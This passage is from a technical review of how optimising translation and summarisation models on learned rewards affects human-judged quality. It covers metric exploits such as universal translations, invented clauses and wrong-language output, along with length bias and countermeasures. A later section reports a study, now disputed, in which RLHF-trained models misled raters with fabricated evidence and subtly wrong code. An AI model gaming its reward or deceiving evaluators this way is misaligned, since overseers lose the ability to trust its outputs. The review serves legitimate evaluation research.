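| | English to Italian | 8.4 → 2.6 | 73.2 → 75.5 |
| | English to Ukrainian | 7.4 → 3.9 | 84.0 → 86.3 |
| | Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 → 1.3 | 86.4 → 88.7 |
| | Czech to German | 4.8 → 2.1 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| | English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |
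| GemTrans | English to Estonian | 7.6 → 5.1 | 45.9 → 51.7 |
| | Czech to Ukrainian | 5.0 → 4.4 | 88.6 → 90.2 |
| | English to Russian | 8.9 → 5.1 | 61.7 → 62.5 |
| | Czech to German | 7.2 → 6.3 | 82.0 → 82.6 |
| | English to Czech | 9.2 → 5.1 | 75.6 → 73.2 |

The automatic score improved in all 11 rows, and the human score rose in eight. In those eight, the size of the automatic gain poorly predicted the size of the human gain. In Russian, GemTrans's automatic score rose by 3.8 points and its human score by 0.8. In Estonian, its automatic score rose by less, 2.5 points, but its human score rose by 5.8.

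CommandA-WMT accounts for two of the three losses. It scored below its base model by a statistically significant margin for Czech to German, and it lost more than half its score in Egyptian Arabic. Training may have pushed the model towards standard Arabic, which would fit what the organisers saw in other systems. The third loss, for GemTrans in Czech, could be due to chance.

These pairs are still not controlled experiments. The tuned systems differ from their base models in both their parameters and how they produce output. Their developers prepared them for this competition, while the organisers ran the base models with one generic prompt. Part of CommandA-WMT's gain in automatic scores could also come from MBR decoding.

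### The plan for WMT 2026

The design of the 2026 competition removes some of these obstacles. WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every submitted system except clearly broken ones, and to publish no preliminary ranking from automatic metrics. Annotators can then find good systems that metrics underrate. It also planned to use contrastive evaluation and to include many language pairs without a human reference. Because there is no official automatic ranking, anyone checking whether the 2025 pattern recurred has to compute the metric scores separately and compare them with the human results.

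In Kanojia and colleagues' data from 2026, TranslateGemma again did better on MetricX than with people, though selection may have contributed.

### The cases side by side

None of these evaluations reported human scores for adequacy and coverage separately. The human results below are therefore for overall quality.

| Case | Reward | Automatic result | Who rated what | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
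| Ramos and colleagues, sentence reward | XCOMET | XCOMET +0.58 | 2 translators, 200 items | +2.3 and +3.4 out of 100 |
| Same study, token rewards | XCOMET error marks | XCOMET +1.21 | Same | +2.4 and +1.9 |
| Same study, CPO | XCOMET preferences | XCOMET +0.34 | Same | −5.0 and −1.0 |
| TranslateGemma 27B against Gemma 3 27B | MetricX and four others | MetricX error 4.04 → 3.09 | Professionals, MQM, 10 pairs, number of items not given | Better in 7 pairs, level in 2, worse in 1 |
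| TranslateGemma 12B against Gemma 3 27B | Same | MetricX error 4.04 → 3.60 | Same | Better in 2 pairs, level in 1, worse in 7 |
| *RIVAL* | Model trained on machine translations | Reward rose throughout | No human comparison before and after | – |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | XCOMET and GEMBA, according to the organisers | First in all pairs but one | ESA or MQM, 16 pairs | Shared first place in 2 pairs, last in 1 |
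| CommandA-WMT against Command A | Not named | Better in all 6 pairs shown | ESA, 326 to 450 annotations per system | Better in 4, worse in 2 |
| GemTrans against Gemma 3 27B | Not named | Better in all 5 pairs shown | Same | Better in 4, worse in 1 |

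## Missing and added content that metrics reward

Examining the outputs that a reward favours can reveal whether a trained model has started to omit or invent content, which an overall rating does not show. Researchers who did this found invented clauses, text in the wrong language and text unrelated to the source.

### One hotel review for every sentence

Yan and colleagues trained translation models on six metrics in turn, including BLEURT. The models translated between English and German, Chinese or Finnish. For each source sentence, the model generated 12 candidates by beam search, and training raised their expected reward.

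Training the English-to-German model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15 per cent, but its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score became negative. Its most common output on the test set was a clumsy German hotel review that begins roughly "Location of the hotel was basically excellent, hotel staff largely courteous". The model produced this review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a version differing by one capital letter for another 386. The outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences, compared with 11.55 bits for the references, which were all different.

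BLEURT scored the review 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you". Yan and colleagues call such an output a universal translation, because it scores well whatever it is supposed to translate.

Yan and colleagues traced the review to the translation training data, which contained many sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable". A model can easily generate frequent sentences like these, even for an unrelated source. BLEURT overrated them, so training made them more probable, and they appeared among the candidates more often. The researchers suspect BLEURT overrates them because its own training data came from similar texts.

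They found a related fault in BARTScore, a metric that uses a language model's probabilities and no human ratings. One version led to universal suffixes, which a model could append to a correct translation without lowering the score. The suffix would leave the translation's coverage intact but reduce its relevance, the criterion that concerns added meaning.

Shu and colleagues saw no collapse when they tested BLEURT as a reward in 2021, but they translated only into English, used an earlier version of BLEURT and trained briefly. Yan and colleagues also found that the other metrics stayed broadly in line with BLEURT when translating into English. They saw the collapse when translating out of English. BLEURT's score peaked within 550 training steps in every direction into English, but kept rising for 5,750 steps from English to German. Both teams kept the version of the model with the highest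 reward, and Yan and colleagues' English-to-German version was the one that wrote hotel reviews. The 2021 result may hold for its own conditions, but it does not show that BLEURT is a safe reward in general.

Two changes stopped the collapse. One gave about half the weight to the standard training objective, which makes the human translations more probable. The other combined BLEURT with a second metric, and the outputs were then as varied as the references. Yan and colleagues collected no human ratings, so it is unclear whether the changes also led the models to convey more of the source.

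### Rules for length and language

A reward that reads the source might seem harder to satisfy with unrelated text. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, tested this with QE metrics. For each source, the system generated eight candidates and learned from the one with the highest score. One Chinese heading had these rewards for translation into English:

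| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" (correct) | 2.84 |
| The same heading followed by five invented rules, such as "Never drink alone" | 5.60 |
| A German translation of the heading | 4.58 |

Both faulty outputs scored higher than the correct one, so a system that generated all three would learn to invent the rules. Such errors could stay rare for most of training and then quickly become common.

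He and colleagues added two rules. A candidate could not be selected if a program identified its language as wrong, or if the ratio of its length to the source's fell outside a set range. They chose the range to cover the most frequent half of the length ratios in human translations. The effect was largest for the translation model NLLB, on four language directions among English, Ukrainian and Czech:

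| Average over four directions | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward optimisation | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| QE reward | 73.6 | 41.4 |
| QE reward with the two rules | 79.3 | 65.9 |

Without the rules, COMET scores rose even though many outputs were in the wrong language. He et al. suggest that COMET shares this weakness with the QE metric, which comes from the same family.

Professional translators then compared a different model, LLaMA-2-7B, before and after training with the rules. The trained model's translation was better or equally good in 92.5 per cent of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3 per cent from Chinese to English. Because these figures include ties, a model that had hardly changed would also score well. The translators judged overall quality and did not compare training with and without the rules.

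A length rule detects only errors that push the length ratio outside the allowed range. The German sentence about the train to Bonn has 10 words and its full English translation has 12, a ratio of 1.2. Leaving out the storm lowers the ratio to 0.8, which a range of 0.9 to 1.4 would exclude. Replacing the storm with a strike keeps the ratio at 1.2, so the rule would miss the error. He and colleagues acknowledge that invented content is hard to detect this way and could still cause over-optimisation.

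### A reward that counts matching words

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found similar faults in MetricX, a much newer metric. Used without a reference, MetricX scores translations from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. One example is an English sentence about making gymnastics safe, to be translated into Chinese.

| Output | MetricX |
|---|---|
| Chinese, with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry about safety | −2.05 |
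| Korean translation | −2.36 |
| A Chinese translation given twice | −2.91 |
| English paraphrase of the source | −3.08 |

Even the paraphrase, which translates nothing, loses only about an eighth of the scale. The example includes no correct translation, so it shows that MetricX is too lenient but not that it scores errors above good output. For another sentence, an English paraphrase scored −0.66, much higher than a Japanese translation (−3.59) and a Chinese one with invented content (−3.70).

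Repeating the translation exploits the input format of MetricX, which works with or without a reference. When there is a reference, it simply follows the translation, so a second copy of the translation can pass for a perfectly matching reference. A small model trained only on the QE score learned to repeat its translation every time, but larger models did not.

Training LLaMAX, a multilingual language model with 8 billion parameters, on MetricX alone raised its share of wrong-language output from 8 to 92 per cent. Liu and colleagues therefore combined MetricX with a language check and a word-alignment score:

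- reward = −25, if the output is in the wrong language
- reward = MetricX + 20 · F1, otherwise

To calculate F1, a program represents every word of the source and the output as a vector and pairs words that are similar enough in both directions. If it finds a pairs between m source words and n output words, then

precision = a/n, recall = a/m, F1 = 2a/(m + n).

This treats relevance as precision and coverage as recall for single words. For the Bonn sentence, with m = 10, suppose each word has at most one partner and "is" and "of" have none.

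| Output | Pairs | Words | Precision | Recall | F1 | 20 · F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train to Bonn is not running today because of the storm. | 10 | 12 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 18.2 |
| The train to Bonn is not running today. | 7 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 15.6 |
| The train to Bonn is not running today because of the storm, and tickets are refundable. | 10 | 16 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 15.4 |

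The omission lowers the reward by 2.6 points and the addition lowers it by 2.8. If MetricX wrongly scored either faulty output a point or two better than the complete translation, the complete translation would still have the higher combined reward.

Liu and colleagues compared LLaMAX models trained with different parts of this reward:

| | Wrong language | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
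| Before training | 7.7% | 83 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 |
| Full reward | 4.4% | 65 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 |

The language check almost eliminated wrong-language output, but the translations were still 27 per cent longer than the references. With the alignment score, the excess fell to 5 per cent. This suggests less padding, although outputs that are too long and too short can offset each other in an average.

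#### What native speakers preferred

Native speakers compared LLaMAX's translations from before and after training with the full reward. They saw each pair in random order and chose the better translation or called the two equal.

| | Trained model better | Equal | Original model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Liu and colleagues do not report the number of items or raters. The Kannada result would be significant under a sign test even with 50 items (p < 0.001). The Portuguese result would be significant with 100 items (p ≈ 0.04) but not with 50 (p ≈ 0.16).

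The preference for Kannada is one of the clearest gains from reward optimisation that human raters saw in these studies. But the raters gave only an overall verdict, so the gain could have come from better coverage, less invented content or fewer outputs in the wrong language. Nobody rated the model trained without the alignment score, so the human results do not show how much that score contributed.

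### Is coverage one more target to exploit?

The alignment score could reward translations that mix two languages, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. The language check often missed such mixtures. Liu and colleagues therefore added a program that finds passages in another language and masks them before the other two programs run, so that copied words no longer count as matches.

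The formula may also reward repetition. It counts pairs instead of distinct words, so a repeated word can earn credit twice. If the Bonn translation ended "because of the storm, the storm", it would have 12 pairs and 14 words, and F1 would rise from 0.91 to 1.00. The average length of 65 tokens does not suggest that the trained model repeated words, but longer or stronger optimisation might lead it to. Counting each source word only once would remove the incentive.

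Alignment also does not test whether the meaning is right. If the program pairs "strike" with "Sturms" because they play the same role in the sentence, the score does not penalise the false reason. The threshold for a pair is low (0.001, where the similarities of one word to all the others sum to 1), which makes such pairs more likely. A good idiomatic translation, on the other hand, may have few words that match the source one by one, and the score would then push the system towards literal wording, which some raters also prefer.

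The weight given to the alignment score also matters. Liu and colleagues tried six weights and compared the results on two learned metrics and spBLEU, which is BLEU calculated on parts of words. They gave output in the wrong language the lowest possible score on the learned metrics.

| Weight of F1 | spBLEU | MetricX (0 is best) | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9 | −4.38 | 73.6 |
| 5 | 18.3 | −4.82 | 74.0 |
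| 10 | 19.2 | −5.17 | 73.4 |
| 15 | 19.6 | −5.15 | 72.9 |
| 20 | 19.7 | −5.27 | 72.5 |
| 25 | 16.7 | −5.35 | 71.1 |

The researchers chose a weight of 20 for the alignment score because they trusted spBLEU more than learned metrics for judging a model trained on a learned metric. That is reasonable, but a developer who trusted XCOMET would have chosen 5. All three metrics were worse at 25 than at 20, so the alignment score can itself be over-optimised. Finding the best balance would require human ratings of coverage and relevance at several weights.

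A coverage term therefore helps with the omissions and additions that a QE metric misses, but it is also imperfect. Its main advantage, as with using several metrics to select a translation, is that its errors differ from MetricX's.

### A reward without references in 13 languages

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, trained NLLB to translate from English into 13 languages, using a reward that gave equal weight to CometKiwi and LaBSE. They included LaBSE, which measures the similarity between vector representations of the source and the translation, to discourage fluent but unfaithful output. In four of the languages, one bilingual speaker per language compared translations of up to 50 sentences from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced which.

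| Target language | Gain in chrF++ | Trained model preferred | Original preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 3.94 | 68% | 8% | 24% |
| Bengali | 1.98 | 20% | 31% | 49% |
| Turkish | 0.91 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Polish | 0.41 | 35% | 41% | 24% |

(chrF++ is a version of chrF that also counts matching words.) Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that people notice only large gains. The Chinese result is clear, but much of it may be due to one fault, NLLB's tendency to confuse Traditional with Simplified Chinese. A reader would notice the right script at once, regardless of any change in coverage. In Bengali, the original model won 14 comparisons to 9, which is compatible with either no difference (p ≈ 0.4) or a real loss. With one rater and so few items, the study cannot establish how large a gain must be for people to notice it.

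It also found another route to bad output. For each source, the system generates 12 candidates, and training uses each reward r relative to the group:

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation + 0.0001).

When the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.05, a candidate 0.1 above the mean gets A = 2.0. Late in training, the candidates may score almost the same. If the standard deviation falls to 0.0005, a candidate only 0.001 above the mean still gets A = 1.7, so a meaningless difference changes the model almost as much as a real one. In a long training run, the Tibetan model's chrF++ score fell below 2, although its best earlier version had improved on the original.

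Garcia-Estrada and colleagues checked the reward before training. For 50 sentences per language, they scored a human translation, four increasingly damaged versions of it and a nonsensical text, then correlated the scores with the intended order. The correlation for Tibetan was 0.87, about the same as for Japanese, which did not collapse. Arabic had the highest correlation, 0.96, but the smaller Arabic model barely improved.

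The separate scores were more informative. CometKiwi's correlation was only 0.12 for Tibetan. Its next lowest was 0.81, for Yoruba, and another run, translating from Spanish to Yoruba, also deteriorated late in training. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are a reason to test each part of a reward separately. A scale that ends in nonsense is also an easy test, because a metric can order most of it correctly and still fail to detect a single missing clause.

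### Challenge sets before training

A challenge set provides a harder test. Each item contains a good translation and a version with one known error, and the metric should prefer the good one. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, collected such items for 68 kinds of problem, including omission, addition and untranslated text. The usual score is

(items ranked correctly − items ranked wrongly) / all items,

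so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. WMT's 2025 task on automatic evaluation, which Lavie and colleagues describe in their *Findings*, also supplemented its ordinary data with challenge sets from the organisers and participants.

A developer can build a small set for their own texts and languages. One way is to delete a phrase from the source and translate both the full and the shortened source:

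| | Translation with the storm | Translation without the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Source with the storm | Correct | Omission |
| Source without the storm | Addition | Correct |

All four combinations use natural sentences, so the metric cannot detect the error from clumsy wording. A metric that simply prefers longer or shorter text will do well on one row and badly on the other, so comparing the two rows reveals that preference. Further items can pair the source with a translation into the wrong language, an untranslated copy of the source, or a translation of a different sentence.

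Predicting the effect of training requires knowing the size of a metric's penalties as well as its share of correct rankings. Suppose a metric deducts 0.3 points on average for an omission and 2.0 for an addition. Candidates for the same source also differ in fluency and other respects, which gives their scores a standard deviation of 1 point. If these differences are independent and normally distributed, an incomplete candidate will outscore a complete one with probability Φ(−0.3/√2), or 42 per cent, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A candidate with added content will outscore one without it only 8 per cent of the time.

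| Errors with too small a penalty | Human criterion most at risk |
|---|---|
| Omissions | Coverage |
| Additions | Relevance, which some studies call adequacy |
| Wrong meaning at the same length | Both coverage and relevance |
| Wrong language or unrelated text | Every criterion |

In this example, the developer should expect coverage to decline first. The developer can then plan the human evaluation with coverage as the deciding criterion and enough items to detect a loss. The developer could also add an alignment term to the reward and rerun the challenge set before training. This prediction is rough, because a metric that is insensitive to omissions may do no harm if the system rarely produces them.

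No test set prepared in advance would have contained the German hotel review, because it emerged during training. A developer can look for such texts by scoring outputs from each saved version of the model against the wrong sources, or the wrong references if the metric uses them. An ordinary translation should lose most of its score, while a universal one will keep it.

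## Summaries trained on a learned reward, and raters who are misled

Coverage is harder to judge in a summary than in a translation, where a rater can count any missing clause as an error. A summary has to leave out most of its source, so raters must first decide which content was important enough to keep, and two careful raters may disagree. Length complicates the judgement further, because a system can often raise its coverage just by writing more.

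### A reward trained on comparisons of summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They wanted each summary to convey the post to someone who read only the summary.

The researchers hired people to compare pairs of summaries of the same post. Before seeing the post, these labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. On a subset of the comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent).

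The reward model learned from about 65,000 such comparisons. For a post x, a preferred summary y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, training minimises the average of

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the preferred summary scores 1.5 and the other 0.5, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.31. Only the difference between the scores matters, so Stiennon and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the human-written summaries an average reward of 0.

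They then trained the summariser by reinforcement learning on

R = r(x, y) − β · ln(p_after(y | x) / p_before(y | x)).

The second term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, a supervised model trained to imitate human-written summaries. This procedure is now widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Labellers preferred the summaries of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. A supervised model about ten times larger managed only 43 per cent. To find out what had improved, Stiennon and colleagues also had labellers rate four criteria separately from 1 to 7:

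| Criterion | A score of 4 | A score of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Lacks at least one important piece of information needed to understand the situation | Covers all the important information |
| Accuracy | Makes at least one substantial claim that the post contradicts or does not mention | Contains nothing incorrect or misleading |
| Coherence | Mistakes or confusing phrases make it a bit hard to understand | Is perfectly clear |
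| Overall quality | Represents the post acceptably but needs significant improvement | Represents the post excellently |

A single unsupported detail, however small, limited the accuracy score to 5.

The models trained on the learned reward beat the supervised ones on all four criteria, especially coverage. The larger reward-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, earned a 7 for overall quality on 45 per cent of its summaries, against 20 per cent for the supervised model of the same size and 23 per cent for the human-written summaries. Accuracy rose too, so the models did not gain coverage by inventing content. This is much clearer evidence of better coverage than the translation studies provide, but the reward-trained models also wrote longer summaries.

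### How much of the gain was length

According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models converged on the longest length allowed. The reward model favoured length even more than people did. When one person improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 66 per cent of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, the rate was 89 per cent for both people and the reward model.

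To separate length from other differences, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons. It has the form

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a_A − a_B + γ · ln(L_A / L_B)),

where a_A and a_B measure the quality of the two systems, L_A and L_B are the lengths of their summaries, and γ is the effect of length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and gives the preference expected at matched length. For the larger trained model, the preference over human-written summaries fell from about 70 per cent to about 65. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model.

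Most of the overall improvement therefore remained after controlling for length. But the adjustment was for overall preference, and Stiennon and colleagues give no length-controlled score for coverage. Extra length helps coverage more directly than it helps the other criteria, so controlling for length may shrink the coverage gain by more than a third.

Length can have a large effect on scores. In a test on news articles, labellers scored the first three sentences of an article higher than its human-written highlights.

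| | Characters | Overall quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |
| First three sentences, adjusted to the shorter length | 314 | 5.68 |

The adjustment deducts 0.34 points for every 100 characters, and the lead drops from 0.69 points to 0.14.

Such an adjustment is unreliable outside the range of the data. The larger Reddit-trained model's summaries of news articles averaged 175 characters, and their scores rose by 0.87 points per 100 characters. Extending that trend to 316 characters predicts a score of about 6.5, higher than any system in the study achieved. But the lengths of the model's summaries had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so hardly any can have been that long.

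Matching lengths before people rate anything is safer. A developer can generate several summaries of each text with each system and have raters compare only pairs whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10 per cent. This shows which system conveys more in the same space. These pairs may be untypical of both systems, so raters should also compare the ordinary outputs to show which system people prefer in use.

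### Human preference past the peak

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise before people noticed the summaries getting worse. They trained a series of models on an earlier version of the reward model, with different penalty strengths, and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation, but as optimisation increased, people's preference for them fell further below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the reward was negatively correlated with human preference.

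Lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then 0.05 raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 9.4 and then 19.0. On the distance scale that Gao, Schulman and Hilton later used, d = √KL, these are 1.9, 3.1 and 4.4. The highest KL in the experiment was 250 (d of about 16). The finished 6.7-billion-parameter model, which used a later reward model, had a KL of 14 (d = 3.7).

The rise and fall match the curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton obtained using a model as judge instead of people. The labellers also found summaries from best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning about equally good when the average reward was the same.

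Stiennon and colleagues optimised for ROUGE, a word-matching metric for summaries, by using it to select from up to 2,048 candidates. Human preference peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the learned rewards.

The labellers gave only an overall preference, so this experiment does not show whether coverage or accuracy deteriorated first. In a separate test, Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of embarrassing stories, although these posts do not ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the original summary higher only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the larger one. A system trained on the smaller model could learn to add the question to every summary, much as one version of BARTScore led to universal suffixes in translation.

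### A reward for factual consistency

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, chose a narrower target. Their reward came from an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another:

reward = (1 − α) · ln P(the article entails the summary) + α · ln(p_before / p_after).

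The first term penalises unsupported claims but not omissions, so a summary that makes only one true, trivial statement could score nearly the maximum. The second term keeps the model close to a supervised summariser, which had learned to include relevant content.

Roit and colleagues tested the method on BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. For 100 articles, three raters answered yes-or-no questions about each summary and were told to answer "no" for even a slight fault. The two trained versions in the table differ in the weight α and in how randomly they choose words.

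| | Supervised model | Trained, α = 0.2 | Trained, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the entailment model | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported, according to raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Captures the main idea | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Contains no inessential details | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The entailment model greatly overestimated how many summaries were fully supported, but for the version with α = 0.1, its estimate of the gain was close to the raters' (31 percentage points against 29). With α = 0.2, it predicted a gain of 19 points and raters found 12.

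The questions did not cover completeness. A summary could pass the main-idea question while omitting every other important point, and the question about inessential details favours summaries that leave things out. So coverage, as Stiennon and colleagues defined it, could have fallen while all these ratings rose.

Some loss of detail is likely, since the summaries became up to 18 per cent shorter. Roit and colleagues write that with a weaker penalty the model learned to mention fewer details to avoid inconsistencies. They examined 60 cases in which a change during training reversed the entailment model's classification, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the summarisation model had dropped a detail, such as a time or a place, and in 13 it had replaced a specific statement with a vaguer one. In one case it first wrote that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter"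 after a boy's death, and later mentioned only the arrest. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the human-written ones.

Shortening a summary can improve its accuracy rating even if the system is no better at getting facts right. Suppose an article has six important facts, and each fact the system states has an independent 90 per cent chance of being correct.

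| Facts stated | Chance that the whole summary is correct | Important facts conveyed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9⁵ = 59% | 4.5 of 6 |
| 3 | 0.9³ = 73% | 2.7 of 6 |

By the same reasoning, if every token carried an equal, independent risk of error, making the real summaries 18 per cent shorter would have raised the supported share from 27 per cent to roughly 35 per cent. Raters judged 57 per cent to be supported, so brevity alone does not explain the gain, though dropping the riskiest details first could explain more of it.

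#### The two rewards on the same posts

Roit and colleagues also trained a model on the Reddit data and compared its summaries with those that Stiennon and colleagues had published.

| Reddit posts | Supervised model | Consistency reward | Human-preference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.7 | 26.6 | 37.1 |
| Supported, according to the entailment model | 94.1% | 99.4% | 94.6% |

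The system trained on the preference reward wrote summaries 40 per cent longer than the system trained on the consistency reward, but they had more unsupported content, as measured by the entailment model. That model also served as the consistency reward, so the comparison favours the system trained on it. Nobody rated the two sets of summaries side by side, and the underlying models differed.

People disagree about how to weigh accuracy against coverage. Stiennon and colleagues describe a post by a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress and about her bridal party. One summary covered both subjects but added that she was unsure whether to try on dresses, which she had not said. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labellers preferred the first summary and three preferred the second.

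#### Newer rewards for coverage

Later work tries to reward both criteria at once. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summariser whose output must allow another model to reconstruct hidden parts of the original text. A language model scores the precision and recall of each reconstruction, and the reward is

R = average of (precision + recall) − λ · (summary length / maximum length).

The last term is there because the quality score alone may favour overly long summaries. λ therefore sets how much added coverage justifies an extra sentence, and human ratings could inform that choice.

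A reward can also favour one kind of content. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes summaries that combine information about a user from several sources. When the reward was the probability that another model gave to the correct prediction about the user, the reward rose during training, but the summaries concentrated on the user's activities and included little from the other sources. An average coverage score could miss this, so raters should check each source separately.

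*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) gives a language model nearly the same definition of coverage that Stiennon and colleagues gave their human labellers, and uses the model's answers as reward labels. Using the same model to evaluate coverage afterwards would be metric interference.

In *ReFeed* (2025), human annotators match a list of key facts to the sentences of a summary. Completeness is the share of key facts that the summary contains, much like a count of atomic content units, and conciseness is the share of summary sentences that contain a key fact. A system that pads its summaries to cover more facts will score higher on completeness but lower on conciseness. *ReFeed* compares methods of revising finished summaries, so it does not show the effect of reward training, but the same protocol would work for comparing summaries from before and after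 such training.

### When raters approve wrong answers

All the human results so far depend on raters noticing errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes errors harder to notice. They used two tasks with known correct answers, so they could check whether the answers raters approved were right.

In the first task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. The raters, 35 experienced readers, saw the passage and had three minutes to decide between two possible answers. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write their own tests and run the code. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task and did not tell the raters which model had produced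 an answer.

They trained the question-answering model with two rewards. One came from human judgements of similar arguments, and the other from users' general preferences between chatbots. The programming reward checked only whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
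|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three experiments. For the last row, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the rise. The raters did not become less careful either, since they used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

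The untrained question-answering model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence, while the trained one argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, correctness did improve, and the models misled raters much less often.

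The size of these effects is now disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They add in a forum post, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, that they do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

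The rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does. They still show that raters' approval can rise without any gain in correctness, at least under a flawed training procedure. Neither task was summarisation, so how often this happens with summaries is unknown.

### Telling perceived from actual improvement

Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, t the share of correct outputs that raters approve, and f the share of wrong outputs that they approve. Then

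approval = c · t + (1 − c) · f.

Suppose half the outputs are correct and raters approve 80 per cent of those. If training raises f, the share of incorrect outputs that raters approve, from 40 to 65 per cent and changes nothing else, overall approval rises from 60 to 72.5 per cent even though the outputs are no more accurate. Adding raters of the same kind would measure approval more precisely but would not remove the error, because they would share the same weakness.

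Raters need the source to judge coverage, because a fluent summary doesn't show what it leaves out. They also need time to read the source. Wen and colleagues supplied the passage, but a rater reading 250 words a minute could have read only about a fifth of it in three minutes. Reddit posts of at most 512 tokens are much easier to check. For longer texts, raters can read the source and list its most important points before they see either summary, so that a persuasive summary does not influence what they consider important.

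Another check tests what readers learn from a summary instead of asking whether they approve of it. Someone who has not seen the summaries writes questions about the important content of the source, and other people answer them using only one summary. *MaxIM* (2026) uses this format with a model as the reader. Each question has four possible answers and a fifth option for "not enough information". A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1/3, and the fifth option scores 0, so guessing at random among the four answers scores 0 on average (1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0).

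With human readers, the separate counts are more informative than the total. Suppose readers answer ten questions from summaries written before and after training:

| | Correct | Wrong | Not enough information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5.67 |
| After training | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6.33 |

The score rises and fewer questions go unanswered, which suggests better coverage. But the number of wrong answers doubles, so the new summaries may also be more misleading. Readers should not already know the subject, or they may answer from memory.

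Experts can also audit a random part of the sample without a time limit. Gao, Sicilia and Shi's formula for combining a metric with human ratings can then be used, with expert ratings replacing the human ratings and ordinary raters' scores replacing the metric. Suppose ordinary raters see a coverage gain of 0.5 points on 800 texts. On another 200 texts, which the experts audit, ordinary raters see a gain of 0.6 points and experts find 0.2. With a weight λ of 0.5, the estimated gain is 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.15 points, less than a third of the gain the ordinary raters saw.

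The experts must rate summaries from both before and after training, because training may have changed how often the ordinary raters are misled.
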